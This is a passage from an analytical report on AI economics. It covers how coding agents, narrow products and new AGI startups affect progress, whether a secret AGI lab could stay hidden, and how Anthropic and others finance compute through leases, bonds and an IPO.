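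Thomas Kwa, also at METR, reaches a lower estimate from different evidence. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold. Assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and can partly replace other work, Kwa calculates that total output rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate covers only the gain from coding tools, and others at METR disagree with his model. By Cotra's method, a 2.8-fold increase in labour would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. The 1.4 figure happens to match METR's estimate for all developers.

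AI agents could still be a good way to spend money. Anthropic's agents would cost about $700 million over six months if they kept using 12% of research compute, as they did in one week of July. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, the lab gained nearly five extra months of progress in that time. By the rule in the previous section, doubling research compute for the same six months would have cost about $6 billion and added about seven extra months. The comparison is very rough, since it ignores the cost of developing the agents, but it suggests that the agents were several times cheaper per month gained.

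### General models overtake specialised ones

In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it on general text and 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from its own archives. The final training run used 512 chips for about 53 days, which would cost $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents, scoring about 61% to GPT-4's 57%.

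GPT-4 took nearly 100 times as much compute as Bloomberg's model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of general versus narrow training. Bloomberg might have done better with OpenAI's budget, but it could not justify spending that much on one industry, whereas OpenAI could spread the cost over customers in every industry. As those customers switch to general models, money that used to pay for separate narrow systems goes to the labs that build general ones.

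In protein design, general models can now do part of the work of specialised ones. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4b micro, a specialised model trained on protein data. In November 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

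RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. The RFdiffusion and GPT-6 experiments used partly different targets, which matters because success varied a lot between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 hits on one target and only one on another.

| Test | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
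| New small proteins that attach to a target, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in an earlier experiment) |
| Designs built around a fixed piece of structure, on a computer | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designs with a requested overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% (OpenAI model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

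The general models did better overall in the computer tests, though GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on designs built around a fixed piece of structure. oaoage notes that the models may have memorised some of the answers, and that they are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. The laboratory result is better evidence, and there the general model did worse and depended on narrow tools. These results suggest that general models can now do much of a specialist system's job but still need specialist systems to finish it.

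### Products that compete with research

The case against narrow products is strongest when chips are scarce. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and demand was so high that Sam Altman said the company's GPUs were "melting". Greg Brockman later said that OpenAI had taken compute away from research to meet the demand, and described this as sacrificing the future for the present.

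In 2025, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai used less compute for serving customers than for research. Meta is the exception because its recommendation systems serve billions of people. Zuckerberg said Meta's ratio of serving compute to training compute was probably much higher than at most other companies.

Whether serving customers is a loss to research depends on what the revenue can buy. Suppose investors pay for 100,000 chips. A lab could use them all for research, or it could use 30,000 to serve customers who pay $50,000 a year per chip. Assuming no other costs, the lab would earn $1.5 billion a year to spend on more research chips.

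| Yearly price of each extra chip | Extra chips | Chips for research, with the product | Chips for research, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 75,000 | 145,000 | 100,000 |
| $40,000 | 37,500 | 107,500 | 100,000 |
| $50,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| None for sale | 0 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

The product helps research as long as an extra chip costs less than a chip earns by serving customers. Anthropic could still get extra compute in the third quarter of 2026, though at a high price, so its products probably increased its research that year. They may also have raised the price of compute for everyone else. Todd suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tools could explain the 30% rise in chip rents early in 2026. If so, those tools reduced the research compute that a rival with little revenue could afford.

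Products can also change which models a lab trains. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule for minimizing error with a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion for a model of that size. With the same compute, Meta could have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. It chose the smaller model because it had many users to serve. This may have helped research in the end, since serving a smaller model leaves more chips free. But Meta stopped training while the model was still improving, because it wanted the chips to test ideas for Llama 4.

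There is less evidence that products draw researchers away from AGI research. Jerry Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to explore research that he said was hard to do there, but he did not say that products were the reason. After ChatGPT's release, Meta set up a second AI group to bring generative models into its products, alongside the research laboratory it had run for a decade. Some researchers probably moved from open-ended research to product work with deadlines. But many engineers in such a group would otherwise have worked on adverts or left for another product company, so not all of them are a loss to AGI research.

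Product work can distract a lab from research, but it can also give researchers useful problems that a lab without customers would miss. Millions of users find failures that no test covers, and Meta learned that training on code improves a model's reasoning while it was trying to improve an assistant.

### Which shortages narrow AI relieves

Profits from advertising and revenue from coding tools can help an individual company that is short of money. They help the field as a whole less while chips are scarce, although steady revenue over several years gives chip makers a reason to build factories. Sales to gamers similarly supported Nvidia's chip development before it was widely known that AI would need the chips.

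Methods from narrow systems help relieve a shortage of ideas, but slowly and unpredictably. Nobody in 2016 could have predicted which parts of AlphaGo would matter for language models. Tree search was central to AlphaGo and seemed promising, but DeepSeek could not make it work for language models. Supporters of narrow research can therefore argue that a varied field produces useful surprises, but they can't easily tell a funder interested in AGI which projects to choose.

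Coding agents mainly relieve a shortage of skilled labour. People at Anthropic have used them to test ideas they already had but would otherwise have skipped. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". If agents begin to supply ideas that researchers would not have had, they will relieve the shortage of ideas, which LeCun and Sutskever consider the most important shortage.

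### What would show that narrow products slow general AI

Sudden product successes offer the best test of whether diverting compute to products slows research. OpenAI did not plan for its image generator to become so popular, so the loss of research compute had little to do with how well the research was going. Its records should show how many experiments it postponed, how many of those it later ran, and whether its algorithms improved more slowly over the following months. If researchers finished the delayed work within weeks, the harm was small. If they dropped whole lines of work and didn't return to them, the product probably slowed progress toward general AI, at least at OpenAI.

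The test would also have to account for the money a launch brings in. A launch that delays research by three months could still speed it up over two years if that money pays for new data centres. Researchers would need to compare similar launches at labs that could buy replacement chips and labs that couldn't. If the complaint is right, there would be lasting slowdowns even at labs that could buy chips, because products would still take management's attention and the best engineers. If slowdowns appear only at labs that couldn't buy chips, the problem is the chip shortage.

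Labs without products could provide another comparison. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, puts all of its compute into research. If it matched an established lab's result with much less research compute, and without copying methods that lab had already found, that would be strong evidence that products distract researchers. A failure would be less informative, since the company also has a much smaller budget and a different research plan.

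Outside audits of how labs divide their compute would make this easier to judge. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. A similar audit could separate research from products and cover several years. The case that narrow products slow general AI would be hard to deny if labs that moved compute and senior researchers into products then improved their algorithms more slowly than similar labs, and if the extra revenue never brought their research back to its earlier path.

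## What openly declared and secretive AGI companies did with their money

Since 2023, investors have put billions of dollars into new companies that want to build general AI and have little or nothing to sell. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares six of them. These six make a rough natural experiment because the funded ones all have far more money than Goertzel ever asked for and are spending it on different methods. Several should do well if earlier AGI projects mostly lacked money. If those projects lacked ideas instead, most of the new companies should achieve little, though one with the right idea might catch up on a small budget.

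| Company | Founded | Known funding | Method | Released by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $8 billion | Secret | Nothing |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | $4.6 billion | Language models that anyone can download | One model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | More than $2 billion | Language models that customers can adapt | A customisation service and several models |
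| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | Learning by trial and error, without human data | Nothing |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | $1.03 billion | World models | No product; affiliated researchers publish papers |

Together these five have raised about $17 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to build one product, a safe superintelligence. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", Fortune (2024) reported. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. Seven months later, still without a product, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

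Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg it was $5 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*. SSI had used Google's TPUs since 2025. Nvidia's money and its new Vera Rubin systems should increase SSI's compute about tenfold within a year. If SSI spent all $5 billion on compute at the rates used earlier, it could pay for about 35 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

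Sutskever has said publicly that he wants models that generalise as well as people do, but has not said how SSI hopes to achieve this. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI had built a model that updates its own weights while it reads, which would be a form of continual learning. The investor Gavin Baker had said a launch was imminent. By 25 November SSI had released no model, product or paper, and FutureSearch put the chance that this would continue through 2028 at 40%.

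The timing of the Nvidia deal is more informative than the rumours. In November 2025 Sutskever said that AI had more companies than ideas. Eight months later, in the announcement from NVIDIA (2026), he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Taken at face value, his statements imply that SSI lacked ideas for two years and then lacked compute. A company that is raising money has an incentive to say this, but Nvidia got a rare look at the research before it invested.

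### Companies that use familiar methods

Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has behaved much more like an ordinary business. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Its main source of revenue is Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt AI models to their own work. The hedge fund Bridgewater uses Tinker for financial tasks, according to Fortune (2026). FutureSearch estimates that the company was earning $150 million to $250 million a year by late November 2026.

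In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that anyone can download. The company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). Inkling would score about 25 on the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests. A newer model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31, while the tenth-best model in the world scores 51, according to FutureSearch.

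Thinking Machines is likely to get much more compute. In March 2026, NVIDIA agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, and also invested in the company. But Thinking Machines still has to finance the systems, and FutureSearch expects only about 0.7 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2028.

In September, Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In early November, the company was still preparing the round, at a valuation of about $40 billion. By then a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to an article on a Russian business site (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*).

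Reflection AI, which also builds open language models, has raised more money, $4.6 billion so far. Its staff grew from about 60 to 230 in a year. It rents chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The money raised so far would cover that rent for about two and a half years if the company had no other costs. Its first model, Beam 1.0, came out in October and scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index.

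Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, is a much larger case. *AGI Research* (Javaheri, 2024), a brief for the data company PitchBook, puts its funding at $6.1 billion by September 2024. At the end of 2025 it had more than a third as much computing power as OpenAI. Yet FutureSearch names it among the companies that have failed to keep up with the leaders, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic. If xAI had lacked only chips, it would probably have kept them, though it may also have needed the rent. Either way, its experience is evidence that a large cluster is not enough to keep up with the leaders.

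### Companies that bet on a different method

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience. Its investors Huang and Lin describe the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation". In June the company chose Google Cloud as its preferred supplier and agreed to install one of the largest Vera Rubin clusters there, according to Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*. FutureSearch has found no models, papers or products from the company so far.

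AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, but Silver plans to skip that step. His system will lack the pre-training that gave reasoning models their first successes, so it may need an enormous number of attempts before it solves anything difficult. Ineffable therefore needs either a great deal of compute or a way to give its system easy problems before harder ones.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, based in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. It builds world models with a design called JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what will happen next and ignores most fine detail. *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (Patience, 2026) lists industry, robotics and healthcare as AMI's intended markets. Unlike SSI, AMI publishes its research, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. AMI has not said how much compute it has.

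Researchers affiliated with AMI reported in October that a JEPA model with 109 million parameters had beaten a language model about 660 times its size. FutureSearch notes that they used their own measure rather than a standard test, and that the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was not at the frontier. In August LeCun became a partner at an investment firm while remaining AMI's chairman. FutureSearch expects AMI's first product in early 2028.

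Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and compute, lets investors bet more directly on ideas. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the lab raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January. The lab evidently expects to need a lot of money even though it hopes to use less compute.

### Why investors pay for a company with nothing to sell

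In early 2025 Palazzolo, in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, asked why investors kept funding new model developers that had no products, when cheap models such as DeepSeek's threatened the profits of existing developers. Part of the answer is that investors are buying access to a few people. Fortune (2026) reports that a partner at the investment firm Flying Fish approached Silver in early 2024, long before he started a company, so that the firm could invest if he ever left DeepMind. The firm wrote the first cheque for his company, Ineffable, and the partner now works there. FutureSearch's *Forecast Founder Seed Valuations for AI Researchers* estimates what 116 other researchers could raise if they left their labs, partly by comparing them with Sutskever, Murati and LeCun.

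SSI's valuation is about $640 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. But investors own shares in the company, and its researchers can leave. Daniel Gross left SSI for Meta after a year. At Thinking Machines, Murati fired her co-founder and chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and the departures put a planned fundraising at a $50 billion valuation in doubt, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*.

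A small chance of an enormous return can also justify the price. The chance of success an investor needs in order to break even is roughly:

chance needed = price × (1 + required yearly return)^years ÷ (value if it succeeds × share of the stake kept)

Suppose an investor buys into a company valued at $5 billion and wants 25% a year. Success would make the company worth $1 trillion in eight years, and later fundraising would halve the investor's stake. The investor needs a 6% chance of success:

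5 × 1.25⁸ ÷ (1,000 × 0.5) ≈ 6%

That prize is a hundred times larger than in the earlier comparison with a warehouse robot, and it arrives much sooner.

Even a company that never builds AGI may find a buyer. If there is a 40% chance that a larger firm buys the company after two years for the $5 billion it was worth, the required chance of building AGI falls from 6% to about 4.4%. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and SSI refused. Javaheri lists ten AGI companies that PitchBook's statistical model rated as promising in 2024, and for eight of them the model gave a takeover a higher probability than a stock market listing. Its estimates look far too high, since it gave World Labs, then less than a year old, a 94% chance of a successful exit. Still, the expectation of a sale helps explain why investors accept long research plans. But hiring away a company's best people is often cheaper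 for a rival than buying the company, and it pays the shareholders nothing.

Suppliers have another motive for investing. Globes points out that SSI is likely to spend much of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia chips. Unlike a venture capital fund, Nvidia can therefore earn back part of its money even if SSI's research fails. Governments, which can also have their own motives, showed little interest in AGI projects in 2020, but the British government's Sovereign AI fund now owns part of Ineffable.

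FutureSearch argues that backing these companies is a bet against superintelligence arriving soon, because if it did, OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly build it first. It expects SSI to reach the frontier around 2030 or 2031, Reflection and Thinking Machines at about the same time or slightly later, and Ineffable and AMI only in the second half of the 2030s. The forecast's ranges are very wide, and its scoring mostly favors language models. Its author also helped write a well-known forecast of fast progress at the largest labs. The argument doesn't account for investors who expect to resell their shares within three years and so don't need a view about 2031. Other investors may think a company with a new method could quickly overtake the leaders, in which case superintelligence might still come soon.

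### What the word AGI does for a fundraiser

Aiming for AGI helps a company raise money because the possible payoff is almost unlimited. An investor can estimate the market for warehouse robots and refuse to pay more than it justifies, but nobody can set a convincing upper limit on the value of a machine that does most intellectual work. AGI also has no agreed definition or deadline, so a company can miss its early targets without clearly failing. Goertzel could not raise $25 million for AGI around 2010, but Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

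People apply the AGI label loosely because it is useful. PitchBook counted 74 AGI research companies in October 2024, including Databricks, which mainly sells data management software and had raised $4.2 billion. Half of the companies that raised money in the preceding year were then valued at $1 billion or more. Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate scientific research. FutureSearch includes it among the six but is unsure whether it is an AGI company, since it may mostly use other labs' models.

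The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that AI firms use AGI as a sales pitch. If AGI always seems close, investors keep paying for data centres, and the few companies that already control data and compute become more powerful. The institute calls this a "market-preserving function". It adds that AGI lets companies promise cures and climate solutions without explaining how it would deliver them, and that governments may delay regulation because the race appears unstoppable. It compares the situation with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which also won public money through ambitious promises and fear of a foreign rival.

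This is a good account of why companies talk about AGI, but their motive isn't evidence of whether they can build it. Musk and Altman wrote privately about the billions AGI would require long before OpenAI had investors to impress. The institute also relies on the AAAI survey, which has the weaknesses already described, and on scholars who say that AI can only remix what humans have made. That claim is hard to defend now that AI has proved theorems mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

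The criticism fits some companies better than others. Anthropic's customers pay for what its models can already do, so its revenue would continue if investors stopped believing in AGI. SSI has no revenue, and its $32 billion valuation depends almost entirely on that belief. Thinking Machines is in between. A $40 billion valuation would be at least 160 times its yearly revenue, so investors would be paying for much more than Tinker.

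### How large a project could anyone hide?

If a company were secretly close to AGI, the public record would be a poor guide to what money can buy. How much a project can hide depends on whether it wants to keep its existence, its method or its models secret. Anyone can find out who runs and funds SSI, but not how its system learns. Large labs also have models they don't release, though the staff and chips used to build them are known.

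A secret company with a large budget would be hard to run. Suppose it wants 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

- **Money.** At $3,800 a month per chip, the rate FutureSearch gives for Anthropic's rented chips, the company pays about $4.6 billion a year. Very few investors can provide that, and they will want their own experts to examine the research. Nvidia and SSI did not even try to hide their deal, only its size, and that leaked.
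- **Chips.** Nvidia or a cloud company has to supply them during a shortage, when disappointed customers ask who got there first. The buyer can use several cloud accounts or company names, but somebody at the supplier still has to approve a customer that spends billions.
- **Power.** FutureSearch estimates that each chip needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The total is 310 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. A new site on that scale needs permits, a grid connection and hundreds of builders.
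- **Staff.** Well-known researchers stop publishing, tell former colleagues where they work and update their online profiles. Fortune learned what several of Ineffable's founders do from LinkedIn.

Each of these leaks becomes more likely as more people are involved. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99 raised to the number of people. That chance is 95% with five people, 61% with 50, and less than 1% with 500.

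A government could hide more because it can pay from a classified budget and punish people who talk, and it may already own suitable buildings with power. But it would still depend on the same few chip factories. A company could also hide a large project inside an ordinary business, for example by describing a training cluster as capacity for cloud customers, but it would still need to keep its engineers and accountants quiet.

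A small project has few of these problems. Ten researchers at $1 million each and 500 rented chips at $2 an hour would cost less than $20 million a year. One rich founder could pay for that without outside investors, and a cloud company would see the project as just another mid-sized customer. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, which shows that a serious lab doesn't always need to raise money in public. So the lack of evidence for a secret AGI company is a good reason to doubt that a very large one exists, but hardly any reason to doubt that small ones do.

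A small secret project could succeed only with an idea whose value could be shown on a few hundred chips, which wasn't possible for many important methods. If the idea looked good but needed a thousand times more compute, the founders would have to approach investors and chip suppliers, which would make the secret much harder to keep. They could avoid this only if the idea worked on the machines they already had, the case Levin and Maas describe as one last, cheap step to AGI.

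Known labs commonly have secret models. Anthropic has acknowledged having three in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. These labs don't need to explain new spending on chips or staff, because outsiders already expect it. FutureSearch says people learned how capable Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model was through leaks and the opinions of independent experts. It expects to learn about SSI's progress the same way.

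Leaks are better evidence that something exists than of what it can do. Even Baker, who was an investor in SSI, appears to have been wrong about its launch date. Public products therefore understate what the leading labs' money has bought, probably by several months of progress. SSI has stayed silent, so it could have a breakthrough or very little.

### Which results would favour money, and which ideas

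The new companies are too few and too young to settle the argument. SSI is about 29 months old, and Ineffable and AMI are each about a year old. OpenAI took more than four years from its founding to produce GPT-3. SSI also never promised to publish anything along the way, so its lack of output is not yet a failure.

The sample is also biased. We know about these companies because they raised huge sums, so the comparison leaves out those that failed to raise money or closed quietly. They raised those sums because their founders had already succeeded elsewhere, so if one does well, the cause could be the money, the founder's talent or the easy access to chips that fame brings. If a larger firm buys all or part of a company, as Alphabet did with Vicarious's robotics business, outsiders may never learn how well the company's original method would have worked.

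Thinking Machines and Reflection offer the cleanest test of whether money limits progress, since both use methods close to those of the leading labs. If Thinking Machines gets its gigawatt of chips in 2027 and its models then rise from far behind into the top five, it probably lacked compute before. If it gets the chips and stays behind, as xAI did, it was probably missing methods or people that money had not bought. Its staff losses complicate the test, because it could gain chips while losing researchers.

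The case for ideas would be strongest if Flapping Airplanes, AMI or Ineffable matched a frontier model on independent tests with about a hundredth of its training compute. The company should also disclose how much compute its experiments used, since a small final run could again hide a much larger search. AMI's test would have to include planning in unfamiliar physical surroundings, because a language benchmark would not measure what the company is trying to build. A system from Ineffable that learned to program or prove theorems without human examples would be impressive even if it were still worse than Claude.

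SSI's results over the next two years could support both those who think money limits progress and those who think ideas do. If SSI matches the leading labs soon after its compute grows tenfold, the idea would have come from about 50 people and the first $3 billion, but nobody outside would know whether it worked before Nvidia's $5 billion arrived. SSI could answer this by publishing how the same method performed at its old and new scales. If the method already beat others at equal scale on the old machines, that would be evidence that the idea mattered more than the new money. If its advantage appeared only on the new machines, SSI had been short of compute, and so of money, for longer than Sutskever's account suggests.

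## Whether investors can keep paying

OpenAI and Anthropic both sought money from investors in the autumn of 2026, with very different results. On 6 November OpenAI received the first $11 billion of a round in which it had hoped to raise $30 billion. Two weeks later Anthropic completed its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. The IPO and a separate sale to its suppliers raised about $117.6 billion before fees, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

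One lab can run short of money while another has plenty, but the larger question for the field over the next two to four years is whether investors will fund compute growth at its recent pace. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent at a yearly rate of $39 billion. At fourfold growth, that rate would reach $158 billion after one year and $631 billion by autumn 2028, more than nine times its annualized 2026 revenue.

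### Where the money comes from

A lab can pay for compute from its revenue or by selling shares. It can also have someone else buy the chips, then repay the buyer over several years.

| Source | Who puts up the cash | What the lab owes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Customers | A working product | Anthropic's operations produced $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026 |
| Share sales | Investors | Nothing fixed, but existing owners hold a smaller part of the company | Anthropic's IPO |
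| Rented capacity | A cloud company | Rent, often with a minimum total | Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Bonds | Lenders, usually to a cloud company | Rent that helps the cloud company repay them | Microsoft's $25 billion of new debt in autumn 2026 |
| Chip leases | Lenders, to a company set up to own the chips | Fixed payments for about five years | $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic will use |
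| Supplier financing | A chip maker or cloud company, in cash or as a guarantee | Shares, or orders for the supplier's products | Broadcom's guarantee on that chip lease |

Renting lets a lab use far more hardware than it could buy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic invested only $482 million in long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, while its compute bill was $8.9 billion. Cloud companies had already paid for the chips and buildings with their own profits and borrowing. In return, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

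Some suppliers also invest in their customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Part of Amazon's and Nvidia's money will return to them as sales, as with Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence.

### What one gigawatt costs

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $45 billion, judging by the loans for Anthropic's expansion described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than one gigawatt of chips, and $15.2 billion for buildings that can hold 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. A sponsored article on The Information reports a similar estimate, of up to $50 billion, from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

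If equal yearly payments repay a loan over n years at interest rate r, then:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $34.5 billion at 6% over five years | $8.2 billion |
| Buildings | $10.6 billion at 7.75% over ten years | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
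| Staff, repairs and the owners' profit | A guess | $1.0 billion |
| Total | | $11.4 billion |

The first line assumes that the chips are worthless after five years. If they kept a third of their value, the rent could be about $2 billion lower. But Anthropic's reported rent of $3,800 a month for each of Nvidia's newest chips comes to nearly $15 billion a year per gigawatt, which is higher because a cloud company charges for its own risk and profit.

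If compute makes up 55% of a lab's operating costs, as it does at Anthropic, a lab that pays $11.4 billion for a gigawatt needs about $21 billion in revenue to cover all its costs. But only the chips that serve customers bring in revenue. If those chips use a third of the gigawatt, each dollar spent on serving customers has to earn about $5.50. Anthropic earned more than that in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and revenue at $16.3 billion, or $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent. If competition forced Anthropic to cut its prices by a third and customers didn't use more, it would earn only about $4.50.

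### Epoch AI's case study

In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion a year, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Lenders had agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the case tests whether they will lend against future growth.

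The largest loan pays for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, expect to pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027, in about 16 instalments as the chips arrive. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

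| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Protection if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no guarantee |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get that money, Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom accepts this risk, up to about $29 billion, because it helps make the chips, so it profits when Google sells more of them.

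A similar arrangement covers the buildings at five sites. At Lake Mariner, for example, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% through its project companies to build 378 megawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings for at least ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease. Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares in exchange for this promise.

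Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic didn't have to raise the full cost itself, and some lenders took on $4.5 billion of risk without Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

Epoch AI says its conclusion depends on suppliers continuing to share the risk, and limits its claim to the near term. It also warns that the 2.75 percentage point gap between the A2 and B interest rates overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. Even with Google's support, Lake Mariner pays 7.75%, which suggests that lenders worry about other risks, such as construction delays.

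At the price of the first deal, the chips alone for the planned 20 gigawatts would need about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it would be responsible for up to $580 billion, which is hard to imagine for one company. More suppliers would have to help, or more lenders would have to accept the B group's terms. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had grown to $47 billion by May, so the lenders' early confidence looks justified, but they might not have the same confidence in a lab that is growing more slowly.

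### Checking the study against the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, mostly supports Epoch AI. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier. The reported net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, made because notes that convert into Anthropic's shares had risen in value (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss from running the business was $693 million.

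Anthropic's third quarter was less encouraging. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but the cost of compute rose 77%. Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter and below the roughly $1.78 it needed to break even. Some of that compute will help produce better models later, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the business is getting worse.

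Reports of the filing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars on how much Anthropic has promised to spend, mainly because they count different contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes capacity that Google may supply from 2028 to 2031. Later totals leave this out but add other obligations. The last figure below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

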